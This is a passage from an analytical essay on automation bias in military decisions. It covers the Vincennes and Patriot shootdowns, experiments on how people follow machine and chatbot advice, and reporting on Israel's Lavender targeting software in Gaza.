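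Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied on the data from Aegis alone, he might not have fired. Aegis had made no wrong recommendation for the crew to catch, and they would have been more likely to spare the airliner if they had trusted the system more.

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita therefore count the Vincennes as a case of bias *against* automation. That goes a little too far, because the crew neglected to look at Aegis but do not seem to have distrusted it. Kahn and colleagues also write that the system identified the aircraft as civilian. But Aegis recorded a climbing aircraft with a code that a civilian or a military pilot might have sent, and Crowe thought the sensors had not clearly ruled out an F-14.

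Misplaced trust in the machine did play some part further up the chain of command. Fogarty lists confidence in the capability of Aegis among the task-force commander's reasons for agreeing to the attack. But the commander had no usable live data from the ship. He was listening to a radio report from an officer who had not checked the display, so the radar's reputation for high accuracy may have made a human error more believable. This is probably the best support the case offers for Pfaff.

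The reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought that Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as hostile even without the F-14 label, and that the altitude report probably did not settle the question. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". If Crowe was right, better use of Aegis might not have saved the flight, and two earlier decisions mattered more: to label everything from Iran as a presumed enemy, and to fight a gun battle under a civilian air route. Fogarty and Crowe put much of the responsibility for the second decision on Iran, because they held that Iranian gunboats had started the fight and Iranian controllers had let the airliner take off into it.

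### Two aircraft in eleven days

The Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. In March and April 2003, it was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In one, someone mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. In the other two, Patriots misclassified coalition aircraft and shot them down, killing three airmen.

The first of these aircraft was a British Tornado crewed by Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, it was returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before midnight Greenwich time on 22 March when a Patriot battery misidentified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. Such missiles home in on radar, so the battery's crew would have believed they were the target. They had about 60 seconds to decide, according to a press report in the AI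 Incident Database.

The Tornado's transponder should have identified it as friendly, but it did not work. FlightGlobal reported that the suspected cause was a power failure, which the aircrew could not have noticed because the equipment appeared to be working normally. The Patriot crew therefore had a wrong classification from their own system and no friendly signal to contradict it.

A British board of inquiry investigated the shootdown, and Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, presented its findings to Parliament. The immediate cause was that the battery misidentified the Tornado and fired under its rules for self-defence, but he stressed that no single cause was to blame. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403* lists all the contributory factors the board identified, including the criteria the Patriot used to classify something as an anti-radiation missile,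 the rules of engagement for such missiles, the crew's training and firing doctrine, the procedures for checking identification signals, the failed transponder, and how commanders had routed aircraft through the area.

One item on the list, "autonomous Patriot battery operation", means that the battery was operating on its own, not that the missile chose its own target. FlightGlobal connects this isolation with the battery's communications equipment. A crew working alone has fewer people to ask whether a friendly aircraft is on its way home.

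Eleven days later, on 2 April, the Patriot misclassified another aircraft. Two missiles hit an F/A-18C flown by Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy, who was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Register (2004) reported that he died instantly.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. According to Kahn and colleagues, the board compared the shootdowns to holes lining up in slices of Swiss cheese, because several failures, "some human and some machine", had to coincide before anyone died. The board considered the Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software poorly suited to the mission. It also reported that the Army preferred to run the system in automatic mode because this was faster.

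Later work on human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, put more emphasis on the operators' habits. A researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues found that the operators had "an unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" and had in effect handed control to the machine. Critics said the Army's training drilled crews in routines when it should have exercised their judgment. The Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it. Together these influences produced a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

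In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, which required a person to confirm the engagement, and operators confirmed engagements against misidentified targets. Another researcher remarked that a semi-automatic system run by poorly trained staff is in practice fully automatic. This is close to what Pfaff predicts, since the crews could have refused but approved the machine's errors.

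Whether the Tornado shootdown was automation bias in the strict sense depends on what contrary evidence the Patriot crew could reasonably have found. The Tornado was flying home to an allied base, but the Patriot crew had only a minute, no friendly signal, and poor means of asking anyone else. The board's criticism of their training and procedures suggests that a better-prepared crew might have hesitated, but it does not show that this crew ignored anything in plain view, the way the officer beside Rogers had.

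### How the Navy and the Army shared out control

Kahn and colleagues compare Aegis and Patriot because operators of the two systems have very similar choices, but the Navy and the Army have trained them to use the systems very differently.

| | Aegis (Navy) | Patriot (Army) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying an aircraft | By hand, or with up to three kinds of automatic rule that the crew can switch on separately | By hand, or in one automatic mode |
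| Attacking with approval | The system picks out threats and the crew engages them | The system picks out and ranks threats and the crew engages them |
| Attacking without approval | The system fires at targets that meet set criteria unless someone stops it | The same |
| Preferred practice | Several trained sailors help to identify an aircraft | Automatic engagement by default, under guidance from 2002 |
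| Training | A 1991 manual warns that identification equipment may fail | Critics described the drills as rote |

The Army had a good reason for its preference. The 2002 guidance says that decision time against ballistic missiles is very limited, and a crew may have too little time to deliberate. But in 2003 the same batteries were also monitoring airspace full of friendly aircraft. Waiting longer before firing might have saved the Tornado, though it could have been fatal if the target had been a missile.

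The Navy relies on people checking each other, and that check had weakened on the Vincennes. When Rogers moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, he left the main air-defence console to an inexperienced officer who had not completed the formal qualification for the job. The petty officer considered him weak and took on more of a leading role, and others accepted the petty officer's reports. Crist thought the reassignment had removed a double check on information from the air-defence team, but that Rogers could not have foreseen this. Crowe noted that the several people who seemed to agree that the aircraft was descending may not have reached that conclusion independently.

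The comparison covers too few shootdowns to establish which service's approach is safer. The two services faced different threats fifteen years apart, and Kahn and colleagues do not compare how often their crews made mistakes. Their account of the Navy also relies partly on a manual published three years after the Vincennes incident. Under the manual, crews should doubt their identification equipment and send aircraft to look at a contact, but if time is short and the contact does not give the correct response, they must assume it is an enemy. A Navy crew following that rule might also have fired at the Tornado, which did not respond.

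Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach is fail-safe. The outcomes were similar, but the remedies differ. The Vincennes needed a display that made the right answer obvious and someone assigned to check it before repeating a report. The Patriot batteries needed better classification criteria and links to people who knew where friendly aircraft were, because extra attention to a wrong classification would not have corrected it.

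### Who answered for the deaths

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by any American sailor. Crowe went further and argued that Iran bore the principal responsibility. Crist approved of Rogers' decision, given what his crew had told him, but wrote that the performance of the officer beside him left "room for question". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, the inquiry faulted a Commander Lustig for not adequately verifying the information he passed to the captain. Crist had also reported an administrative censure of one person. In a memorandum in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the Defense Secretary told him to withdraw it.

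The inquiry was not independent. Fogarty was a senior officer on Crist's staff, and the order to treat every flight from Iran as a presumed enemy came from within Crist's command. Crist promised to correct that order, but nobody outside the military assessed how much it had contributed to the shootdown. But the inquiry did publish a good deal of evidence that embarrassed the Navy, and its minute-by-minute record lets readers disagree with its verdict.

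On that record, the officer beside Rogers came closest to a culpable error. He had the training to read the altitude, the number was in front of him, and reading it would have taken a second or two. Rogers has a better excuse, because a captain in a gun battle has to rely on his officers, and he had already held his fire once. Part of the fault also lies with how Rogers had arranged the work. The same officer was responsible for defending the ship and the wider force against aircraft and for reporting to headquarters by radio, and Fogarty recommended removing the radio job from that post.

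The American inquiry into the Tornado was equally lenient. Central Command investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a news release on a military website. The British board attributed the shootdown to a mix of equipment, rules and training. The Defense Science Board, whose criticisms also covered Lieutenant White's death, faulted how the Army had designed and run the system. Kahn and colleagues mention no disciplinary action over either aircraft.

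None of these operators became a moral crumple zone, because their superiors did not blame them for a system they could barely control. The opposite danger is that an inquiry finds so many contributing causes that nobody answers for any of them. The Patriot crews may well deserve to be excused for acting "within existing procedures", but the people who wrote those procedures cannot use the same excuse. Commanders are harder to excuse for the second shootdown than for the first. By 2 April they knew that a Patriot had killed a friendly crew, and they had had eleven days to tighten the rules for firing, though doing so carried some risk of letting a real missile through.

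## Experiments on following machine advice

The shootdowns leave open how often machines lead people into errors they would otherwise have avoided, because nobody can rerun the last minutes of flight 655 with the same crew and a different computer. Experiments come closer to an answer. Researchers plant mistakes in a machine's advice, give the advice to some people but not others, and compare how often each group goes wrong. The experiments are less realistic, because most participants are students or members of the public and no lives depend on their choices.

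### Pilots and the wrong engine

Much of the early work took place in flight simulators. In 1992 Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist with instructions to shut down the engine that was not burning. The cockpit instruments contradicted these instructions. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75 percent of these pilots shut down the healthy engine, compared with 25 percent of pilots with a traditional checklist.

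A quarter of the pilots without automation made the error, compared with 75 percent of those with the automated checklist, so the checklist explains about 50 of every 75 errors in the second group. Those 50 are the type of error Pfaff has in mind, made by trained people who had the contrary evidence in front of them. But the experiment covered only one simulated emergency, and it can't show how often real checklists are wrong.

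In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick looked at omission errors as well. Student volunteers did a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Students without it did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that it failed to report, and followed recommendations that contradicted both their training and gauges that were always right.

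People may follow a wrong recommendation to save effort or because they think the computer knows better. According to Skitka and colleagues, as Jovchevski and colleagues report, which reason matters more depends on how hard the contrary evidence is to get. When it was in plain view, a belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted who would follow a wrong recommendation. When people had to look for it, attention and effort mattered more, and the link with that belief was fairly weak. The captain's photograph was further down the file, so on this account her mistake probably had more to do with effort.

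### Friend, enemy or civilian

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the question in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults, a thousand in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia, to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft with some or all of their features obscured, and had seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then suggested an answer, and the person could keep or change their own. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

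People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The suggestions were random, so they should have contradicted the first answer about half the time. If people rarely changed an answer the adviser had agreed with, they probably changed their answers in a little under half of the disagreements.

The best-known result concerns knowledge of AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index combining a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. When the adviser was an AI, people at the bottom of the index had a 20 percent chance of switching, compared with 25 percent in the middle and 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their interpretation, complete beginners are wary of the AI, people with some knowledge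 trust it too much, and experts rely on it about as much as they should.

The switching figures alone don't establish that, because they count changes from wrong to right the same as changes from right to wrong. The top of the curve also rests on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly. A separate, more helpful analysis covers only changes between right and wrong answers, among people who had done poorly in practice. Around half of these changes were improvements among those who knew least about AI, compared with nearly 70 percent among those who knew most. The knowledgeable participants seem to have been better at telling when to change their answers.

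It is also unclear whether most participants should have resisted the advice. During practice, with clear images and no time limit, they got an average of 2.65 out of 5 right on a question with two possible answers, barely better than chance. Someone that inaccurate has good reason to listen to an adviser that has "undergone extensive testing and training", as the researchers described some of theirs. People who did well in practice relied on the AI less. Those with a perfect score switched their answers 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got nothing right.

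Participants did not consistently favor the AI over a human adviser. When the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested and trained, people followed the human analyst more often than the AI. They preferred the AI only when the adviser was still in training. The officer beside Rogers on the Vincennes also trusted people over a machine when he believed his colleagues rather than his own console.

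*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with higher imagined stakes. Participants tried to tell enemy combatants from civilians in an uncertain visual task and decided whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identifications and decisions in most cases, and their performance became substantially worse. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen, although participants trusted the most human-like version slightly more than the least human-like one.

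Since the robot's disagreements contained no information, anyone whose first judgments were better than chance would become less accurate, on average, by deferring to it. The experiment gives good evidence that people will abandon their own view about whom to kill. It gives weaker evidence that they are unreasonable to do so. An army would not knowingly deploy a system that disagreed at random, and people who expect a machine to have passed some tests will give its advice some weight.

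Salatino and colleagues (2025) had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack when enemies were present and the strike might cause collateral damage. The cadets made some decisions alone, some with an AI that leaned towards attacking and some with an AI that leaned towards restraint. Their choices shifted with the AI's advice in the morally difficult cases. They also reported feeling less responsible with either AI, although an indirect measure of their sense of control went up in the difficult cases.

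The lower sense of responsibility is worrying because it appeared with both the cautious and the aggressive AI. If having any adviser makes people feel less responsible, a more careful one will not solve the problem. But people who feel less responsible may still take just as much care. The advice also influenced decisions in both directions, so a cautious system might have led a cadet to spare civilians they would have attacked if deciding alone.

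People may resist more when the machine gives advice about ethics. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of advice on military ethical decisions, participants with a robot adviser often questioned its moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another found the robot useful for intelligence but did not much trust it for advice. No participant with the robot mentioned following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

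This evidence comes from what participants wrote about their decisions, and people who defer to a machine may not notice or admit it. Still, it suggests that the danger lies in accepting a machine's factual findings. The system that recommended the baker's van as a target presented its output as a finding about who the driver was. An officer who would never let a computer decide whether a death was justified may still accept its finding that the dead man was a courier, which largely settles whether killing him was justified.

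### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied everyday reasoning with a modern AI assistant. In three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, they gave 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten.

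In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident explanation. Those with access opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They followed its advice 92.7 percent of the time when it was right and 79.8 percent of the time when it was wrong.

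Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that someone adopts an AI's answer as her own with little or no scrutiny. They treat it as a broader habit of dependence, distinct from automation bias, which they take to concern specific errors. For an officer with a recommendation on her screen, there is little practical difference between the two.

Many of the people behind the 79.8 percent figure would have been wrong anyway. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to think of for themselves, and participants who worked alone got only 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. The drop in accuracy is a fairer measure of the chatbot's effect. People with access to it got 31.5 percent right when it was wrong, about 14 percentage points below those who worked alone. They consulted it on 52.8 percent of these puzzles, so if it affected only the people who opened it, the drop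 among them was 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points. On that assumption, for every 100 times someone consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, people copied roughly 80 wrong answers and made about 27 errors that they would not otherwise have made.

Even 27 in 100 is a lot for puzzles that need only simple arithmetic. But when the chatbot was right, people with access to it got 71 percent right. It was wrong about half the time, so their average accuracy was around 51 percent, still better than people managed alone. A poor adviser can raise average accuracy if the task is hard enough for the people it advises, while also causing many new errors.

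Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for those who worked alone, and it did not clearly fall when the chatbot gave more wrong answers. If the same happens in a targeting cell, an officer's confidence will be poor evidence for her commander that she has checked the file.

The second experiment added a time limit of 30 seconds per puzzle for about half of its 485 participants. It has attracted attention because of its relevance to war. In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article in The Stanford Daily, Gupta (2026) writes that the limit "roughly tripled the odds" that people would surrender to a faulty AI rather than override it. People with the time limit followed wrong advice 72.3 percent of the time, and people without it did so 74.6 percent of the time. The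 limit therefore did not make people follow wrong advice more often, although the quotation could easily be read that way.

The tripling comes from an analysis that pooled the experiments and compared people who followed a wrong answer with people who rejected it and then solved the puzzle. Under time pressure, the second group shrank by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2 percent. Many of the hurried people who rejected the chatbot's answer replaced it with another wrong one. The estimated odds ratio of 3.19 is also very imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a very large one.

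This distinction matters more in targeting than in puzzles. An officer who rejects a wrong target has avoided the wrongful strike, and she does not have to find the right target within seconds. The time limit hardly changed how often people followed wrong advice, which is the result that would matter most to her.

Time pressure cut the accuracy of people working without the chatbot from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, it cut accuracy on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong from 20.4 to 12.1 percent. A commander who shortens the time for each decision should therefore expect more errors. But participants relied heavily on the chatbot even without time pressure, and the experiment does not show that shortening the time will make officers rely on it more.

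### Whether accountability makes people more careful

According to the moral-hazard argument, people take less care when they can pass the blame to a machine, so they should take more care when they can't. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 by telling some participants in a simulated flight task that they would have to answer for how they did. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than those who were not.

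This is probably the most direct experimental support for the incentive that Pfaff describes, because only accountability changed while the machine and the task stayed the same. It also means that people can partly control automation bias. If someone can check more carefully when she expects to explain herself, then her failure to check on other days looks less like an unavoidable limit of the human mind and more like something she can be blamed for.

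The bail judges who followed an algorithm more closely before an election were also accountable to others, but voters could not easily tell whether a particular decision was correct, whereas the experimenter in a simulator study knows the right answer.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for participants without rewards or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, at 92.2 percent against 87.6 percent. So they had become better at telling the chatbot's correct answers from its wrong ones, rather than just more suspicious of it.

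The reviewers' catch rate doubled, but they still missed more than half of the wrong recommendations. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the money, because the same people received both the money and the feedback. Most of it may have come from the feedback, which quickly taught people that the chatbot was unreliable. An officer can't learn this about the system advising her if nobody visits the sites of her strikes.

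*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice become less willing to admit that they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they are rewarded for accuracy. In targeting, "I don't know" is often the most useful thing an analyst can say, because it leads to another day of surveillance instead of a strike.

A 2025 study by Köbis and colleagues in *Nature* also links machines and incentives to wrongdoing, but it concerns people who want to cheat. Participants could earn more money if a machine reported dishonestly on their behalf. They sought more cheating when they could give the machine a broad goal or train it with examples than when they had to specify exactly what it should do. The less explicit methods apparently let them profit from dishonesty without directly requesting it.

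The participants in Köbis and colleagues' study knew what they wanted and got it, so the machine did not mislead them. A person with automation bias, by contrast, wants the right answer but fails to look for it. Shaw and Nave paid people for being right, which made them check more, while Köbis and colleagues paid people for a favourable report, which gave them a reason to use the machine as cover. This second pattern fits a commander better than it fits the captain. A commander who asks his staff to "find more targets" and leaves them to lower the system's threshold may get the strikes he wants without ordering anyone to accept weaker evidence.

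### How much of the decision is the person's

An officer who approves every recommendation has formally made every decision and changed none of them. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, offer a way to put a number on this. They measure a person's *causal responsibility*, the share of the outcome that depends on her and not on the system. Let X be the person's action and Y the system's classification. Then

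responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the entropy of her actions, a standard measure of how hard they are to predict. It equals −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each action. H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once someone knows the system's output. Her responsibility is zero if the output is enough to predict her actions with certainty, because no entropy remains, and one, or 100 percent, if the output doesn't help predict them at all.

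Suppose the captain's system recommends attacking half of the possible targets. If she always follows it, her score is zero. Now suppose she disagrees with it in one case out of ten, equally often in each direction. She still attacks half of the targets, so H(X) is 1 bit. The remaining entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, which raises her score from zero to about 47 percent.

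Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each student saw a rectangle and judged from its length whether an item was intact or defective, while a red or green light showed the system's classification. The lengths of intact and defective items overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. Half of the students had a harder version of the task, in which even an ideal observer would have been right only about 69 percent of the time. For the other half, an ideal observer would have been right about 87 percent of the time. Every student worked with two systems, one that was right 69 percent of the time and one that was right 87 percent.

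The researchers first calculated how much responsibility a perfectly rational person would take on, then measured how much the students actually took on. They also asked the students afterwards how much they had relied on the system and whether they could have done as well without it. The last column below gives the average of these answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where a higher number means the student felt she had contributed more herself.

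| Student's own ability | System | Rational responsibility | Measured responsibility | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weaker | Stronger | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Stronger | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Stronger | Stronger | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The second row shows that weaker students with the stronger system, who should have left nearly everything to it, kept almost half of the responsibility on average. They would have been more accurate if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the light. Douer and Meyer think the students overestimated their own ability. A second experiment with 30 other students produced nearly the same result, with a measured responsibility of 43 percent.

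In that experiment the students also used a second system that was equally good at telling defective items from good ones but was set to be much more cautious. It flagged almost every defective item, but also 65 percent of the good ones. Its green light was right 99 percent of the time, and its red light only about half the time. The students should have trusted the green light almost completely and treated the red light as little more than a reason to check the item. They responded to the red light quite well, but kept doubting the green one. Military systems tuned to miss as few threats as possible will produce many false alarms for the same reason, and their users may learn to discount reliable signals along with unreliable ones.

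These results are the best evidence here for under-reliance, and they are in some tension with Shaw and Nave's. One difference may be effort. Glancing at a rectangle takes almost none, while solving a puzzle takes work that a chatbot can do for you. The chatbot also gave fluent explanations, while the factory system only showed a coloured light. Douer and Meyer's students learned after every trial whether they had been right, so they saw the system fail repeatedly, which may have produced algorithm aversion. None of these studies varied all of these conditions together, so it is hard to say which matters most.

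The students' sense of how much they contributed closely followed their measured responsibility. Across the six combinations of student and system in the two experiments, the correlation was 0.943, where 1 would be a perfect match. But this figure compares averages, so individual students could still have badly misjudged their own contribution. Douer and Meyer also found that the students' opinion of the system explained more of their felt contribution than their actual behaviour did. People who think highly of a system may conclude that they contributed little, regardless of what they did.

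The students also considered other people less responsible when the system was stronger. Asked whether a human who uses the system "remains responsible for the classification process", they gave an average rating of 5.9 out of 7 for the weaker system and between 4.3 and 5.0 for the stronger one. Together with the cadets' answers in Salatino and colleagues' study, this suggests that a good system weakens people's sense that someone has to answer for the result, which could increase the moral hazard.

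The score does not measure blame. An officer who studies every photograph and concludes each time that an excellent system is right will score zero, the same as one who approves everything without looking at any. An officer who ignores the system and tosses a coin will score 100 percent. Even if the captain's score over a year of approvals were close to zero, she could still have opened the file on the baker's van and refused the strike.

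The measure does capture whether a person makes any difference on average. Douer and Meyer conclude that a human in the loop will not necessarily contribute anything meaningful, particularly when the system is much better than she is. An army could calculate the score from its own records. If a unit's approvals were perfectly predictable from the software's recommendations, its commanders could no longer cite human approval as a separate safeguard unless they could show that the officers had really checked.

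### From students to trained crews

Professional training does not remove the tendency to follow machine advice. The pilots in the 1992 simulation knew how to read their instruments. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. The cadets in Salatino and colleagues' study also changed their decisions in response to the AI's advice, though cadets are still in training and a simulated strike is much easier to order than a real one.

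Experience does not reliably prevent these errors. The less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the AI, but in 1998 Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. Perhaps pilots who have seen the automation work on many flights stop expecting it to miss anything. If so, veteran officers may be good at spotting a strange recommendation but still overlook a school that the system has failed to mark.

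The percentages from these experiments do not carry over to military use, because how often people follow wrong advice depends on how hard they find the task, how good they believe the adviser to be and how often it fails. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were close to guessing, which a trained aircraft spotter is not. Their finding about general knowledge of AI is also of limited use to an army, whose officers need to know how one particular system goes wrong. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time. An officer whose system errs once in fifty recommendations gets far less practice at catching mistakes, and she may have better reason to trust it.

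Armies can also shape their users in ways that experimenters cannot. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that armies may be able to manage automation bias better than businesses do because they control testing, doctrine and training. For example, the US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles it more safely. The pilots are right to rely on the computer completely at that moment. But the same control can also train people to trust a machine more than they should, as the Patriot crews of 2003 show.

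The effect of accountability is the finding most worth applying to military decisions, since superiors decide what their officers have to answer for. But holding officers accountable requires someone to determine afterwards whether their decisions were correct, which is much harder after an air strike than in a simulator.

Most of these experiments also tested people one at a time, whereas in a targeting cell an analyst, a lawyer and a commander may all review a recommendation. If each independently caught 40 percent of wrong recommendations, about 22 percent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) would get through. If the lawyer and the commander signed off because the analyst already had, 60 percent would get through.

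## Lavender and target approval in Gaza

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, led an attack on Israel that killed about 1,200 people. The Israeli army then bombed Gaza faster than its usual methods of choosing targets allowed. It reportedly kept up this pace by using Lavender, software that rates how likely each person in Gaza is to be a militant. Participants in the laboratory experiments often failed to doubt the machine's advice even though they were free to, but officers who used Lavender say the army hardly asked them to check its output.

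Most of the public evidence comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets. All six spoke anonymously, and the army denies much of what they said. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully test such claims unless the army gives them access to its systems.

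### From scores to a list

According to the officers, Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. The computer scientist Rainer Rehak, who has studied the system with the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock, calls the method *positive-unlabeled learning* in their interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). The army supplies data on a few confirmed militants, and everyone else is unlabeled, so the software has no list of people known to be innocent. It looks for traits that the known militants share, then scores the rest of the population by resemblance. The data include phone locations, payments, movements and family ties.

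A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a machine similar to Lavender without naming it. The book's examples of traits that could raise a person's score include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that people in a bombed territory may change phones and move often simply because they have fled their homes. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

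Someone has to choose a threshold before a score makes anyone a target. An Israeli colonel explained this step in a 2023 lecture about a machine of this kind: "We rank the results and determine the threshold". Lowering the threshold makes the list longer and tends to make it less accurate, because the people added resemble known militants less closely. The numbers below are invented.

| Threshold | People marked | Militants among them | Wrongly marked | Error rate |
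|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 960 | 40 | 4% |
| 80 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 10% |
| 70 | 4,000 | 2,800 | 1,200 | 30% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 adds another 1,000 militants to the list, but also 1,000 people who are not militants. A man who scores 72 therefore has only an even chance of being a militant, although 70 percent of the whole list are militants. A commander who tested the list at 80 and kept quoting an error rate of 10 percent after lowering the threshold would be badly wrong, because the rate would now be 30 percent.

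A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the number of people marked changed all the time. The army could also lengthen the list by broadening its definition of a Hamas operative. When it did, B. said, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said that the army had trained Lavender partly on data about employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Software that learns from such examples will give high scores to other civilians with similar habits.

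Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that in the May 2021 operation in Gaza it produced 100 targets in a day, whereas the army had previously produced 50 in a year. Gospel's targets are recommendations, and the figures do not show how many strikes followed. In June 2024 the army said that analysts had to investigate Gospel's suggestions independently and get an authorised officer's approval. The army has also claimed that Gospel reduces civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

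The army can destroy a building because Gospel was wrong about what it is used for, or because Lavender was wrong about who a person is. The officers said that other software linked each marked man to a family home, and that a program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted them when he went inside. The army then bombed the house, usually at night.

### What the officers said and how the army replied

About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They judged that 90 percent had links to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. Four of the six sources said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people.

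The Guardian published the army's fullest early reply as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The army replied again on 1 October 2026, after Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary with 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence personnel. The film takes its title from the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians* reports this second reply.

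| | The officers' account | The army's replies |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that scores people and marks suspected militants, 37,000 of them at its peak | "Simply a database" that cross-references intelligence, and not a list of people approved for attack |
| How officers used it | They treated its output almost as an order | It assists analysts, who must verify each target independently |
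| Error rate | About 10 percent, from the army's own sample | The 2024 statement gives no figure |
| What reviewers checked | That the target was a man, in about 20 seconds | Whether the target meets the definitions in international law and army directives |
| Civilian deaths allowed | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant, and over 100 for some senior commanders | An individual assessment for every target, with no automatic limits |

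Some of the army's statements are compatible with the officers' accounts, because the army mostly describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. An army can require analysts to verify each target and still have analysts who spend 20 seconds on it. But the two sides contradict each other on civilian deaths. Two sources said the army decided in advance how many civilian deaths it would accept for any junior militant, and the army says it never makes such assessments by category.

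The army told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That denial is hard to reconcile with the colonel's 2023 lecture, in which he described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants and said it had identified Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. He did not name Lavender and may have been describing a different tool, but either way the army was using software to predict who was a militant.

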